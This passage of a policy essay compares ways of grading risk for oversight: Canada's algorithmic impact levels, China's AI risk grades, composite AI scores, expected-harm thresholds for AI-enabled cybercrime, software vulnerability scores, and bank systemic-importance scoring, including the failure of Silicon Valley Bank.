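| I | 0–25% | None | Software may decide | None | None |
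| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide | Written documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Documentation and a course | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

Departments can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. From Level II upwards, they must also tell the public that they are using automation.

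The directive is an internal government rule that binds most federal institutions but not private companies. The Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows.

Because the deduction is all-or-nothing, a single safeguard point can change a project's level. Suppose a project has 95 risk points, or 56% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. With 61 safeguard points (79%), it stays at Level III, and a human must make the final decision. With 62 points it passes 80%, so its risk score falls to 80.75 (48%) and it moves to Level II, where the software may decide alone. A single answer would matter less if the deduction grew gradually with the safeguard score.

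The total can also hide extreme scores in one or two areas. A project with the maximum scores for impact and decision type, and zero in the other four areas, would have 60 points. That is 36% of the points available, which would put it at Level II. Yet the directive says Level IV decisions often have irreversible and perpetual effects, which is roughly what a maximum impact score means. A rule that set the level by the highest of the six area scores would put this project at Level IV. Real projects rarely score zero in four areas, but the example shows how far the total can depart from the directive's own descriptions.

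### Two employment insurance systems

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one employment insurance system show how the calculation works in practice. The system helps staff manage a queue of claims that may need recalculating. The department's answers gave it 30 risk points and 29 safeguard points. Measured against the current maximums:

1. The safeguard score is 29 / 77 ≈ 38%, well short of 80%, so there is no deduction.
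2. The final score is 30 / 169 ≈ 18%.
3. A score of 18% falls between 0% and 25%, so the system is at Level I.

That matches the published level, which required no expert review and no public notice.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a related system, which identifies the recalculations most likely to change someone's benefit, give it only 27 risk points but place it at Level II. 27 points can't be a higher percentage than 30 on the same scale. The most likely explanation is that the two assessments used different versions of the questionnaire, since an earlier version had 51 risk questions instead of 65. Points totals for older and newer systems are therefore not comparable, and adding questions can move a system to a lower level even if the system hasn't changed.

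### Departments score themselves

The department that wants to use the software also answers the questions about it. The guide recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, which should have evidence ready where applicable. Under the guide, a team that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, an unknown answer is therefore scored as the lowest risk, so a team that never found out whether its data contained personal information would get fewer points than a team that checked and found some.

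Expert review could catch such mistakes, but the Government of Canada's 2025 guide to peer review requires it only from Level II upwards, so a project mistakenly rated Level I can go without it. Outsiders can still read the assessment results, because departments must publish them before the system goes into use. Departments must also complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and update it when the system's functions or scope change.

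There is little evidence on how well this works. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, written for a consultation, lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges. In 2024 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools in the Canadian government, when the official portal held fewer than 30 assessments. Many of the tools make no decisions about individuals or are older than the directive, so the gap does not measure non-compliance. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether two teams scoring the same project separately get consistent results.

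Treasury Board staff also decide how many points each question carries by judging its significance relative to the others, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). Data questions now carry slightly more points in total than questions about the effects on people. The guide does not explain why, though this may be sensible for a government that handles a lot of personal information.

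### China's five grades

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 takes a different approach to combining factors. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, and the country's computer emergency response center released it in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that the framework grades risk by an application's nature, level of intelligence and scale. The five grades run from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

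The framework has no legal force of its own. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a technical document "exploring risk grading methods". Its drafters want regulators in each sector to adapt the grading to their own field. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

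TC260 published a draft of that standard in July 2026. As China Briefing describes it, developers and operators first classify an application by its setting, its task and its capabilities. They then grade the probability and severity of its risks in five domains: computer systems, information, the physical world, human thinking, and ethics. The highest applicable grade becomes the overall grade. Scale of use is no longer one of the three factors, although it could still affect severity.

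This is a maximum rule, so a single mistaken grade can decide the outcome. Suppose an application deserves the lowest grade in all five domains, and assessors have a 10% chance of grading each domain too high. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A maximum rule therefore tends to produce false positives, and more of them as the number of domains grows.

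The consultation runs until September 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method*. Such standards are normally recommendations, though China Briefing notes that regulators often use them to judge whether companies comply with binding laws. It also suggests that companies design their products around a target grade. That could make products safer if a company adds human supervision, or it could lead only to more careful paperwork.

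### Watson's 13 factors

China's grades and Canada's levels concern uses of AI. *Beyond Compute* (Watson, 2025) instead proposes a score for AI systems themselves, so that laws such as the EU AI Act would no longer rely on compute. Assessors would rate a system on 13 factors, for example from 0 to 10, and combine the ratings in a weighted sum.

| Weight of each | Factors |
|---|---|
| 11% | Emergent capabilities (including benchmark results); autonomy |
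| 9% | Algorithmic efficiency; compute needed to run the system; open-source availability |
| 8% | Value alignment; deceptiveness |
| 7% | Training compute; size and architecture; novel architectures and hardware |
| 6% | Distributed training, which is harder to monitor |
| 4% | Training data; use of tools and supporting software |

The list covers most of the ways a system can be more dangerous than one would expect from its training compute. But Watson does not explain how she chose the weights, and some seem inconsistent with her argument. She warns that supporting software can suddenly increase a system's abilities without retraining, yet she gives that factor a weight of 4%, compared with 7% for training compute.

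Because there are so many factors, no single one can change the score much. A downloadable model that rated 10 for both emergent capabilities and open-source availability, and 0 for everything else, would score 2.0. A system that rated 4 for every factor would score 4.0. Watson sets no cut-off, but any cut-off low enough to cover the downloadable model would also cover the other system.

For some factors, it is also unclear whether a higher score means more risk or less. Value alignment is how well a system's goals match human values, and the formula adds it like any other factor. If 10 means excellent alignment, a well-aligned system gains as many points for alignment as a highly deceptive one gains for deception. Assessors could reverse the scale for alignment, but the proposal does not tell them to.

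Watson's framework is an academic proposal without legal force. She accepts that a weighted score may miss some risks and recommends that experts and other interested groups reassess governance strategy twice a year.

### When hazards are related

Even a score that rated every system correctly could lead a regulator to examine the wrong ones, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009). Organisations often score each hazard separately, then work down from the highest score until the money runs out. Cox showed that this generally doesn't reduce risk as much as possible when the benefits of dealing with different hazards are correlated, because the value of dealing with one then depends on which others the organisation deals with.

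A hypothetical regulator has three models to examine. Models A and B are near-copies of the same base model, and there is a 50% chance that the base model gave both of them a dangerous ability. Model C is unrelated and has a 30% chance of being dangerous. Examining A also shows whether B has the ability.

| Models examined | Expected number of dangerous models found |
|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
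| C only | 0.3 |
| A and B | 1.0 |
| A and C | 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 |

Ranking by probability puts A and B ahead of C, so a regulator with time for two examinations examines A and B and learns nothing from the second. If C ranked first instead, a regulator with time for only one examination would examine C and expect to find 0.3 dangerous models instead of 1.0. As long as A and B get the same score because they are identical, no fixed ranking gives the best choice for both one and two examinations.

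The regulator could avoid the mistake in this example by recalculating the scores after each examination, since examining B would add no information once A's result is known. Recalculating is harder when the regulator must commit to several examinations at once. Cox recommended choosing the whole set of actions together, as investors do with a portfolio.

His objection matters most when staff are scarce and models derive from the same parent model, as distilled and fine-tuned models do. It matters less for a legal threshold that places the same duties on the developer of every model above it, because the developer of A must comply whether or not B is also covered.

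### Expert scores compared with observed attacks

Software security, unlike AI regulation, has a long record of outcomes against which to check a score. Its best-known score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Analysts rate properties such as whether an attacker needs a password and whether the flaw exposes confidential data, and a formula designed by experts combines the ratings. Many companies prioritize fixing flaws that score 7 or more.

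The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. Its third version is a machine-learning model fitted to records of past attacks. It uses more than 1,400 facts about each flaw, including whether anyone has published code for exploiting it.

FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains both systems, compared them on 139,473 flaws in October 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of those flaws over 30 days.

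| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Flaws selected | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of selected flaws with no observed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 82% | 96% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 63% | 35% |

The CVSS rule selected 57% of all the flaws and caught 82% of the exploited ones. A random selection of the same size would have caught about 57% of them, so the expert score brought only a modest improvement for so much work. The EPSS rule required less than a twentieth of the work but missed 1,417 exploited flaws, about twice as many as the CVSS rule's 686.

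The comparison is slightly unfair because CVSS measures how bad an attack would be and was not designed to predict whether one will happen, although companies used it for that. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the weights, because EPSS uses far more information about each flaw as well as a formula fitted to data.

EPSS's record of outcomes contains only the attacks that security companies detect, so a flaw that a spy agency exploits quietly may count as harmless. EPSS also doesn't distinguish between an attack on a hospital and one on a hobbyist's website.

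### The case for crude weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes found in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even crude scores often predict better than experts do. He called these models "improper" because nobody had fitted their weights to outcomes, so the weights might all be equal, or even random. The weakness of expert-designed scores is therefore not necessarily a reason for regulators without outcome data to rely on expert judgement of each case instead.

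One of his examples was about applicants to a graduate psychology program at the University of Oregon. Researchers compared several predictions with the ratings faculty gave the students years later. They measured the match by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relation.

| Outcome predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
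| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Student grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all three cases. They also beat the fitted weights in the two student samples, which were small. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns that do not recur among new applicants. The fitted weights did best in the psychiatric sample, which was much larger, with 861 patients.

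Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which factors matter but bad at combining them. A person may give test scores a lot of weight one day and little the next, whereas a formula gives them the same weight every time. This supports using a questionnaire like Canada's over leaving officials to weigh the criteria in Annex XIII without a formula. Dawes's argument also fits the results for the proposed EU capability score, where a plain average selected the same nine models as a score using weights derived from benchmark data.

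The argument depends on two conditions. First, we must know whether a higher value of each factor means more or less risk, just as we know that a higher test score suggests a stronger student. Some of Watson's factors don't meet this condition. Second, the factors must have roughly separate effects, but ability and reach lead to harm from misuse only in combination.

Dawes could also check his crude scores against outcomes, which showed that equal weights worked for those students and patients. Without outcome data, a regulator can reasonably assume that a simple score will be more consistent than a committee, but can't tell whether it is accurate.

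### Why AI regulators can't fit the weights yet

The data for EPSS included thousands of exploited flaws from a single month. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have at least ten recorded events for each weight a model estimates. On that basis, fitting Watson's 13 weights would require about 130 harmful events, and fitting a weight for each of Canada's 65 risk questions would require 650. No AI incident is known to have caused harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic, so there are no data for estimating weights for that kind of harm.

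Lesser harms such as fraud and hacking are common enough to count, but investigators often can't tell which model a criminal used, or whether the crime would have succeeded without one. Models also change quickly, so weights fitted to the chatbots of 2023 may not suit the agents of 2026. Weights that predict fraud might also be useless for predicting a biological attack, because fraud depends much more on how many people use a model.

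The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) recommends estimating AI risks numerically where possible, but says that some estimates would have unacceptably large margins of error. For those risks, it recommends working systematically through scenarios or sources of risk instead. Scenarios can help a regulator choose the factors for a score, but not decide how many points each factor should get.

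The new incident reports in California and Illinois will provide some data, but only from developers covered by those states' compute threshold. A score fitted to those reports would contain no information about dangerous models below the threshold, which a composite index is meant to identify. Legislators could correct this by collecting reports of serious incidents involving models of any size, including reports from victims.

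Canada can test its weights more easily, because people can challenge government decisions and departments already have to monitor their systems' results. The Treasury Board could compare how often officials or courts overturn decisions at each level. A higher rate at Level III than at Level I would be some evidence that the points measure risk, although people can only appeal against mistakes they notice.

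## Limits stated as expected harm

A project can score 56% of the available points on Canada's questionnaire, but that percentage does not correspond to any number of injuries or dollars lost. An analyst can combine factors according to how they lead to harm instead of weighting them. For each kind of misuse, the analyst estimates how many attempts people will make in a year, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm from that kind of misuse, and adding the results gives a total to compare with a limit.

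### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish compute thresholds from two other kinds of limit. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold states how much harm is acceptable and at what probability. For example, a rule might forbid an AI system from adding more than a set number of percentage points to the probability of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage.

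Compute is the easiest of the three to measure and the furthest removed from harm. Only a risk threshold takes account of who can get access to a model and how well defended the likely targets are. It also lets a regulator apply one limit, in deaths or dollars, to different dangers. Separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk.

The drawback is that someone has to estimate the risk. There are few past AI disasters to learn from, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to judge separate steps of an attack, which would make it harder to manipulate the overall estimate.

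For now they recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model which abilities would push the risk above that level, and use the results to help set capability thresholds. Those capability thresholds would guide most release decisions, while compute would remain an initial filter.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

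Under American aviation rules, failures serious enough to prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators must keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. Under British nuclear rules, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, a principle common in British safety law requires operators to keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

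Engineers can check such limits by calculating the probability of a disaster from the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough to measure. Waiting for accidents would take too long, since a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The rarity of disasters therefore doesn't by itself make such limits unworkable. AI misuse is harder to estimate because there is much less data on the individual steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an association of leading AI companies, adds that AI safety rules deal more with deliberate misuse than aviation rules do. Unlike a worn engine part, an attacker can change tactics in response to a new safeguard.

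Other industries don't offer a ready-made limit for AI either. In one survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

In nuclear power and aviation, government agencies set the acceptable level of risk and operators must prove they meet it. Under SB 53, by contrast, each AI company chooses its own thresholds.

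### From phishing attacks to a limit

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for every leading developer. Existing thresholds are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's hacking threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's describes what a model can do. Anthropic dropped its unfinished hacking threshold in February 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and OpenAI applied the safeguards for its "High" level. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed six of ten. It crossed no formal threshold, but Anthropic restricted its release anyway.

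*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in biological thresholds identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

For hacking, Anterola and colleagues

1. divide cybercrime into ten kinds, from phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords) to attacks on critical infrastructure;
2. estimate how much harm each kind does in a year without AI;
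3. use test results as an indicator of what the model can do;
4. estimate how many extra attacks the model would lead to and how many would succeed;
5. add up the extra harm, adjust it for who can use the model, and compare it with a limit.

For phishing without AI, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success:

80 million × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion

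If the public could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, they assume 20% more attempts, with a 12% success rate for the additional ones:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The other nine kinds bring the added harm to $67.9 billion a year. The assumed 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes directly from the model's six successes in ten simulated attacks.

They set the limit at $1 billion, a figure from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. That is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so safeguards such as identity checks and monitoring would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. The table shows their estimates for different kinds of release. The ranges reflect only uncertainty about how much harm cybercrime does without AI.

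| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| The public, through an online service | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Approved customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

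The comparison with SB 53 is loose, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The law's $1 billion limit refers to damage from a single incident, while their total comes mostly from small crimes spread over a year, so phishing could exceed the limit even if no single attack were catastrophic.

The lowest threshold they propose for hacking is a capability threshold, which they say would stand even if the dollar estimates changed. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated attack within 100 million tokens. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This adds no protection, because a model that has succeeded once can't have a true success rate of zero. With the method they name, one success in any number of runs meets the requirement. Requiring at least two successes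 would guard better against a lucky run.

### How far the total moves

The starting figure of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime comes from other researchers, who give a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of crime so that they would add up to $500 billion. They describe the inputs as illustrative and say that better ones would come from crime data, audits and structured surveys of experts.

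The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The results for large companies and existing phishers are calculated from the paper's formula and numbers, and the other results come directly from the paper.

| Change | Added harm from public release |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion a year | $135.8 billion |
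| Attacks on large companies succeed 8.4% of the time, not 60% | $52.4 billion |
| Existing phishers also reach a 12% success rate | $83.9 billion |
| AI defences cancel 75% of the added harm from common crimes | $30.7 billion |
| The model never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |

The 8.4% and the 60% are two estimates of the same probability, one from multiplying estimates for each step of an attack and the other from the simulated attacks. They differ by a factor of about seven, and the paper does not resolve the disagreement.

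Public release stays far above the $1 billion limit in every row, so that conclusion does not depend on any one of these inputs. But in the last row, a model that failed every simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, because most of the total comes from assumed increases in phishing and other common crimes that the test does not measure. A limit that a model can exceed nearly 50 times over while failing the test will not help a regulator tell dangerous models from ordinary ones.

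The estimate for approved customers is below the limit but less reliable. It would rise above $1 billion if criminals' access were a little over three times what the paper assumes, and the paper has no data to support that assumption.

Some kinds of crime also overlap. A stolen password can be the first step in an attack on a company, so adding the losses from password theft to those from company attacks may count some harm twice. A more detailed causal model could represent these links. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explores one such model, a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it.

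### Biology and automated AI research

Anterola and colleagues apply the same method to biological attacks but do not produce a number. Analysts can check estimates for cybercrime against reports of real attacks, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. No existing test is at once widely accepted, hard enough for current models, and broad enough to cover every step.

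The structure of the model is uncertain too. Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is right if an attacker must complete all of them, but it understates the risk if the attacker has more than one way to complete a step. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

The evidence on how much AI helps is thin. In Anthropic's trials with human participants, Claude Opus 4 raised scores for written plans by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below a warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

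Automated AI research has no precedent and could make many dangers worse without leading to any one kind of harm, so it needs a different kind of limit. The paper proposes a limit on the pace of progress, which a model crosses if it makes AI advance at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months.

That figure reconciles two companies' existing thresholds. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's refers to progress at twice the normal rate, which the paper takes to mean over a year. Three months at five times the normal rate produce 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at twice the normal rate produces 24 months' worth. Both are 12 months more than usual.

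The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview scored 161, 16 points above a model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. Crossing the threshold would have taken a gain of about 30 points.

The index can't show whether AI or extra computing power caused an acceleration. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may call for more safety measures whatever its cause. The index also detects an acceleration only after a more capable model exists, and that model can then speed up research further.

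### The judgements inside an index

A composite index depends on guesses about rare events, much as an expected-harm limit does, so one could object to either that such guesses should not decide a company's legal duties. The index's weights conceal its guesses. Watson's weights, for example, imply something about how much each factor contributes to risk, but they are not based on an estimate that anyone could compare with crime data. Companies' release decisions also involve hidden judgements because every release means accepting some level of risk, as Koessler and colleagues point out.

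In a causal model, a reader who doubts the 20% increase in phishing can change that figure and recalculate the total. This makes errors easier to find but does not make the estimates accurate. A dollar figure can also look more reliable than the guesses behind it, and Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this to justify the result they want. People are less likely to mistake a score in points for a forecast of losses.

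### What experts and AI companies prefer

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues from Oxford, the OECD and GovAI asked experts about all three kinds of threshold. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

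| Statement, in brief | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Risk thresholds should inform release decisions | 1.22 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
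| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts had no collective view on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release (an average of 0.00), mainly because they doubted that anyone could estimate the risks reliably.

The experts disagreed most about whether any thresholds should be based on training compute, and almost as much about whether capability thresholds should decide when to pause development. Part of the disagreement over compute was between sectors. Private-sector experts averaged −0.17 on using compute to select systems for scrutiny, while everyone else averaged 0.79. Only about a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector, so this comparison is less certain than the overall averages. Opinions on compute may have changed since the survey, which began in the month that OpenAI released o1, before much of the evidence on reasoning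 models and distillation was available.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes a position close to that of Koessler and colleagues. It describes compute thresholds as useful at best as an initial filter, risk thresholds as promising but too hard to implement for now, and capability thresholds as an effective compromise. The Forum's members have an interest in the question because they already use capability thresholds and choose their own.

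According to the Forum's later report, developers first determine whether a model has a dangerous ability, then whether their safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. The second decision requires a baseline. If developers compare the risk with the risk at a fixed date in the past, a careful company may have to hold back a model while its rivals release similar ones. If they compare it with the risk from models already in use, the total can rise step by step, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a rule allows each new model to increase the number of successful attacks by up to 10%. Five models that each add 9% would raise the total by 54% without breaking the rule. A law that limits added risk therefore has to define the baseline as well as the limit.

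## Banks: supervision by size and by a score of systemic importance

Limits on expected harm depend on estimates of events that have rarely or never happened with AI. Bank regulators have more evidence, because banks publish accounts and hundreds have failed. The United States has used asset size to select banks for stricter supervision since 2010. In 2011 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of regulators from many countries, developed a composite index for the largest banks. Researchers have also tested simple and complex measures of banks' financial health against bank failures in the 2007–09 financial crisis.

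### A threshold in dollars

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress's main response to that crisis, required the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to take stress tests, which estimate their losses in a severe recession, and plan how to close in an orderly way if they failed. Those with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposures had further duties, including meeting the full liquidity coverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

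In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion where it saw a need. The rules the Federal Reserve adopted in 2019 start at $100 billion and become stricter at $250 billion and $700 billion, according to Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026).

Fixed amounts go out of date as prices rise and the economy grows. Reuters reports that the Federal Reserve plans to raise the top threshold to nearly $1 trillion and the threshold for some duties from $100 billion to about $150 billion. It would then adjust its thresholds every five years, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). The thresholds also influence banks' decisions about how much to grow. Banks say that crossing $100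 billion can cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and some have put off mergers that would take them over a threshold.

### The Basel score

The Basel score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the financial system. Its original form uses 12 indicators. For each one, the Basel Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for about 80 of the world's largest banks and expresses the share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. It averages these shares within each of five categories, then averages the categories.

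The table shows results for two American banks at the end of 2015. Each category figure is an average of the indicators published in the Office of Financial Research's *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017).

| Category (20% each) | What it covers | Northern Trust | U.S. Bancorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 17 | 65 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms; securities issued | 28.3 | 45.3 |
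| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of investments, underwriting | 201.3 | 51.7 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, trading | 9 | 32.3 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and liabilities | 23 | 10.5 |

For Northern Trust:

(17 + 28.3 + 201.3 + 9 + 23) / 5 ≈ 56

U.S. Bancorp scores 41, less than Northern Trust, although it had $454 billion in assets and Northern Trust had $120 billion. Northern Trust's higher score comes from handling payments and looking after other people's investments, services that customers would struggle to replace quickly.

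A bank that scores at least 130 counts as a global systemically important bank and must hold extra capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. For scores from 130 to 229, the extra capital is 1% of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for risk). The requirement rises by half a percentage point for each further band of 100 points through the fourth band, and by a full point for each band after that. The list of November 2023 had 29 banks, and by then the score used 14 indicators, according to the ECB (2023).

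### Where size and the score disagree

The Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, concluded that size alone is not enough to identify systemically important banks. It compared Northern Trust with U.S. Bancorp, and the American arm of HSBC with that of TD. Both foreign banks' American arms had more than $250 billion in assets, but HSBC's scored 44 for systemic importance and TD's scored 18. The Office recommended using a modified version of the Basel score for large banks that are not on the global list.

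Among the largest banks, the two methods mostly identify the same ones. The country's six largest banks were all among the eight American banks on the global list. Money and Banking's *Size is Overrated* plots scores against assets at the end of 2016 and calls size an excellent indicator of systemic risk. State Street is the only one of the eight with assets below $250 billion on that chart.

The score's cut-off matters as much as its factors. Northern Trust and U.S. Bancorp both score far below 130, so neither is subject to the surcharge. Federal Reserve researchers suggested that a cut-off of 52 would identify important banks more reliably. This lower cut-off would include Northern Trust but not U.S. Bancorp.

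The Office's contagion index, a second composite, ranks those two banks in the opposite order. To estimate how far losses would spread if a bank defaulted, it multiplies the share of the bank's debts owed to other financial firms by the bank's net worth and by a measure of how much the bank has borrowed. Among 33 banks, Northern Trust ranks 9th on the Basel score and 23rd on the contagion index, while U.S. Bancorp ranks 11th and 16th. Northern Trust's Basel score is high mainly because its services are hard to replace, which the contagion index does not measure.

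The Basel score also caps substitutability at 500 points before averaging. JPMorgan Chase's three substitutability indicators average 1,091, so the cap lowers its overall score from 582 to 464. Without the cap, its Basel surcharge would rise from 2.5% to 3.5%.

The limit also affects Bank of New York Mellon. When JPMorgan announced that it would stop settling government bond trades, Bank of New York Mellon was about to become the only provider of that service. The Office pointed out that the bank's score should rise as a result but would not. In 1985, a computer failure at the bank's predecessor forced the Federal Reserve to lend it $23 billion.

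American regulators also give the largest banks a second score, which replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term funding, and apply the higher of the two resulting surcharges. The second score multiplies dollar amounts by fixed coefficients, so it can rise just because the economy grows. The Federal Reserve promised in 2015 to re-evaluate the framework periodically but did not do so until 2026, according to the Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (2026). The Forum represents large banks, which would benefit from lower scores. The Federal Reserve has since proposed new coefficients with yearly adjustments.

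### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. That was above the $100 billion threshold but below $250 billion, so the bank faced lighter stress-testing rules than larger banks and did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio. Under the original $50 billion threshold, SVB would have had to take yearly stress tests and meet at least a lighter version of the ratio.

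SVB had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lose market value when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 per $100 of face value once similar new bonds pay 4%. CIMB, a Geneva research centre, argues that years of low interest rates and central-bank bond buying had swelled short-term deposits and left many banks exposed to such losses (CIMB, 2025).

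SVB's unrealised losses, the fall in value of securities it still held, grew larger than its capital, according to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. The bank had no government insurance on 94% of its deposits. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

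SVB's losses gave uninsured customers a reason to withdraw their money, and their withdrawals forced the bank to sell more bonds at a loss. An index that multiplied unrealised losses, as a share of capital, by the uninsured share of deposits would probably have ranked SVB very high.

The multi-factor tests then in use measured neither of these things. The 2019 rules moved a bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets into a stricter group if it had at least $75 billion in any one of several other categories, such as short-term wholesale funding (borrowing largely from financial institutions). SVB did not reach $75 billion in any of them.

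The Basel score would almost certainly have missed SVB too. In the Office of Financial Research's figures, two banks of about SVB's size, SunTrust and Charles Schwab, scored 14 and 25. The score is meant to measure the damage a failure would do, not the chance of one. But it would probably have understated the damage from SVB's failure, after which the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits to stop runs on other banks.

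Better classification might not have been enough, because supervisors already had much of the information. An independent review found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it failed. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain, and that it was unclear who had authority to decide.

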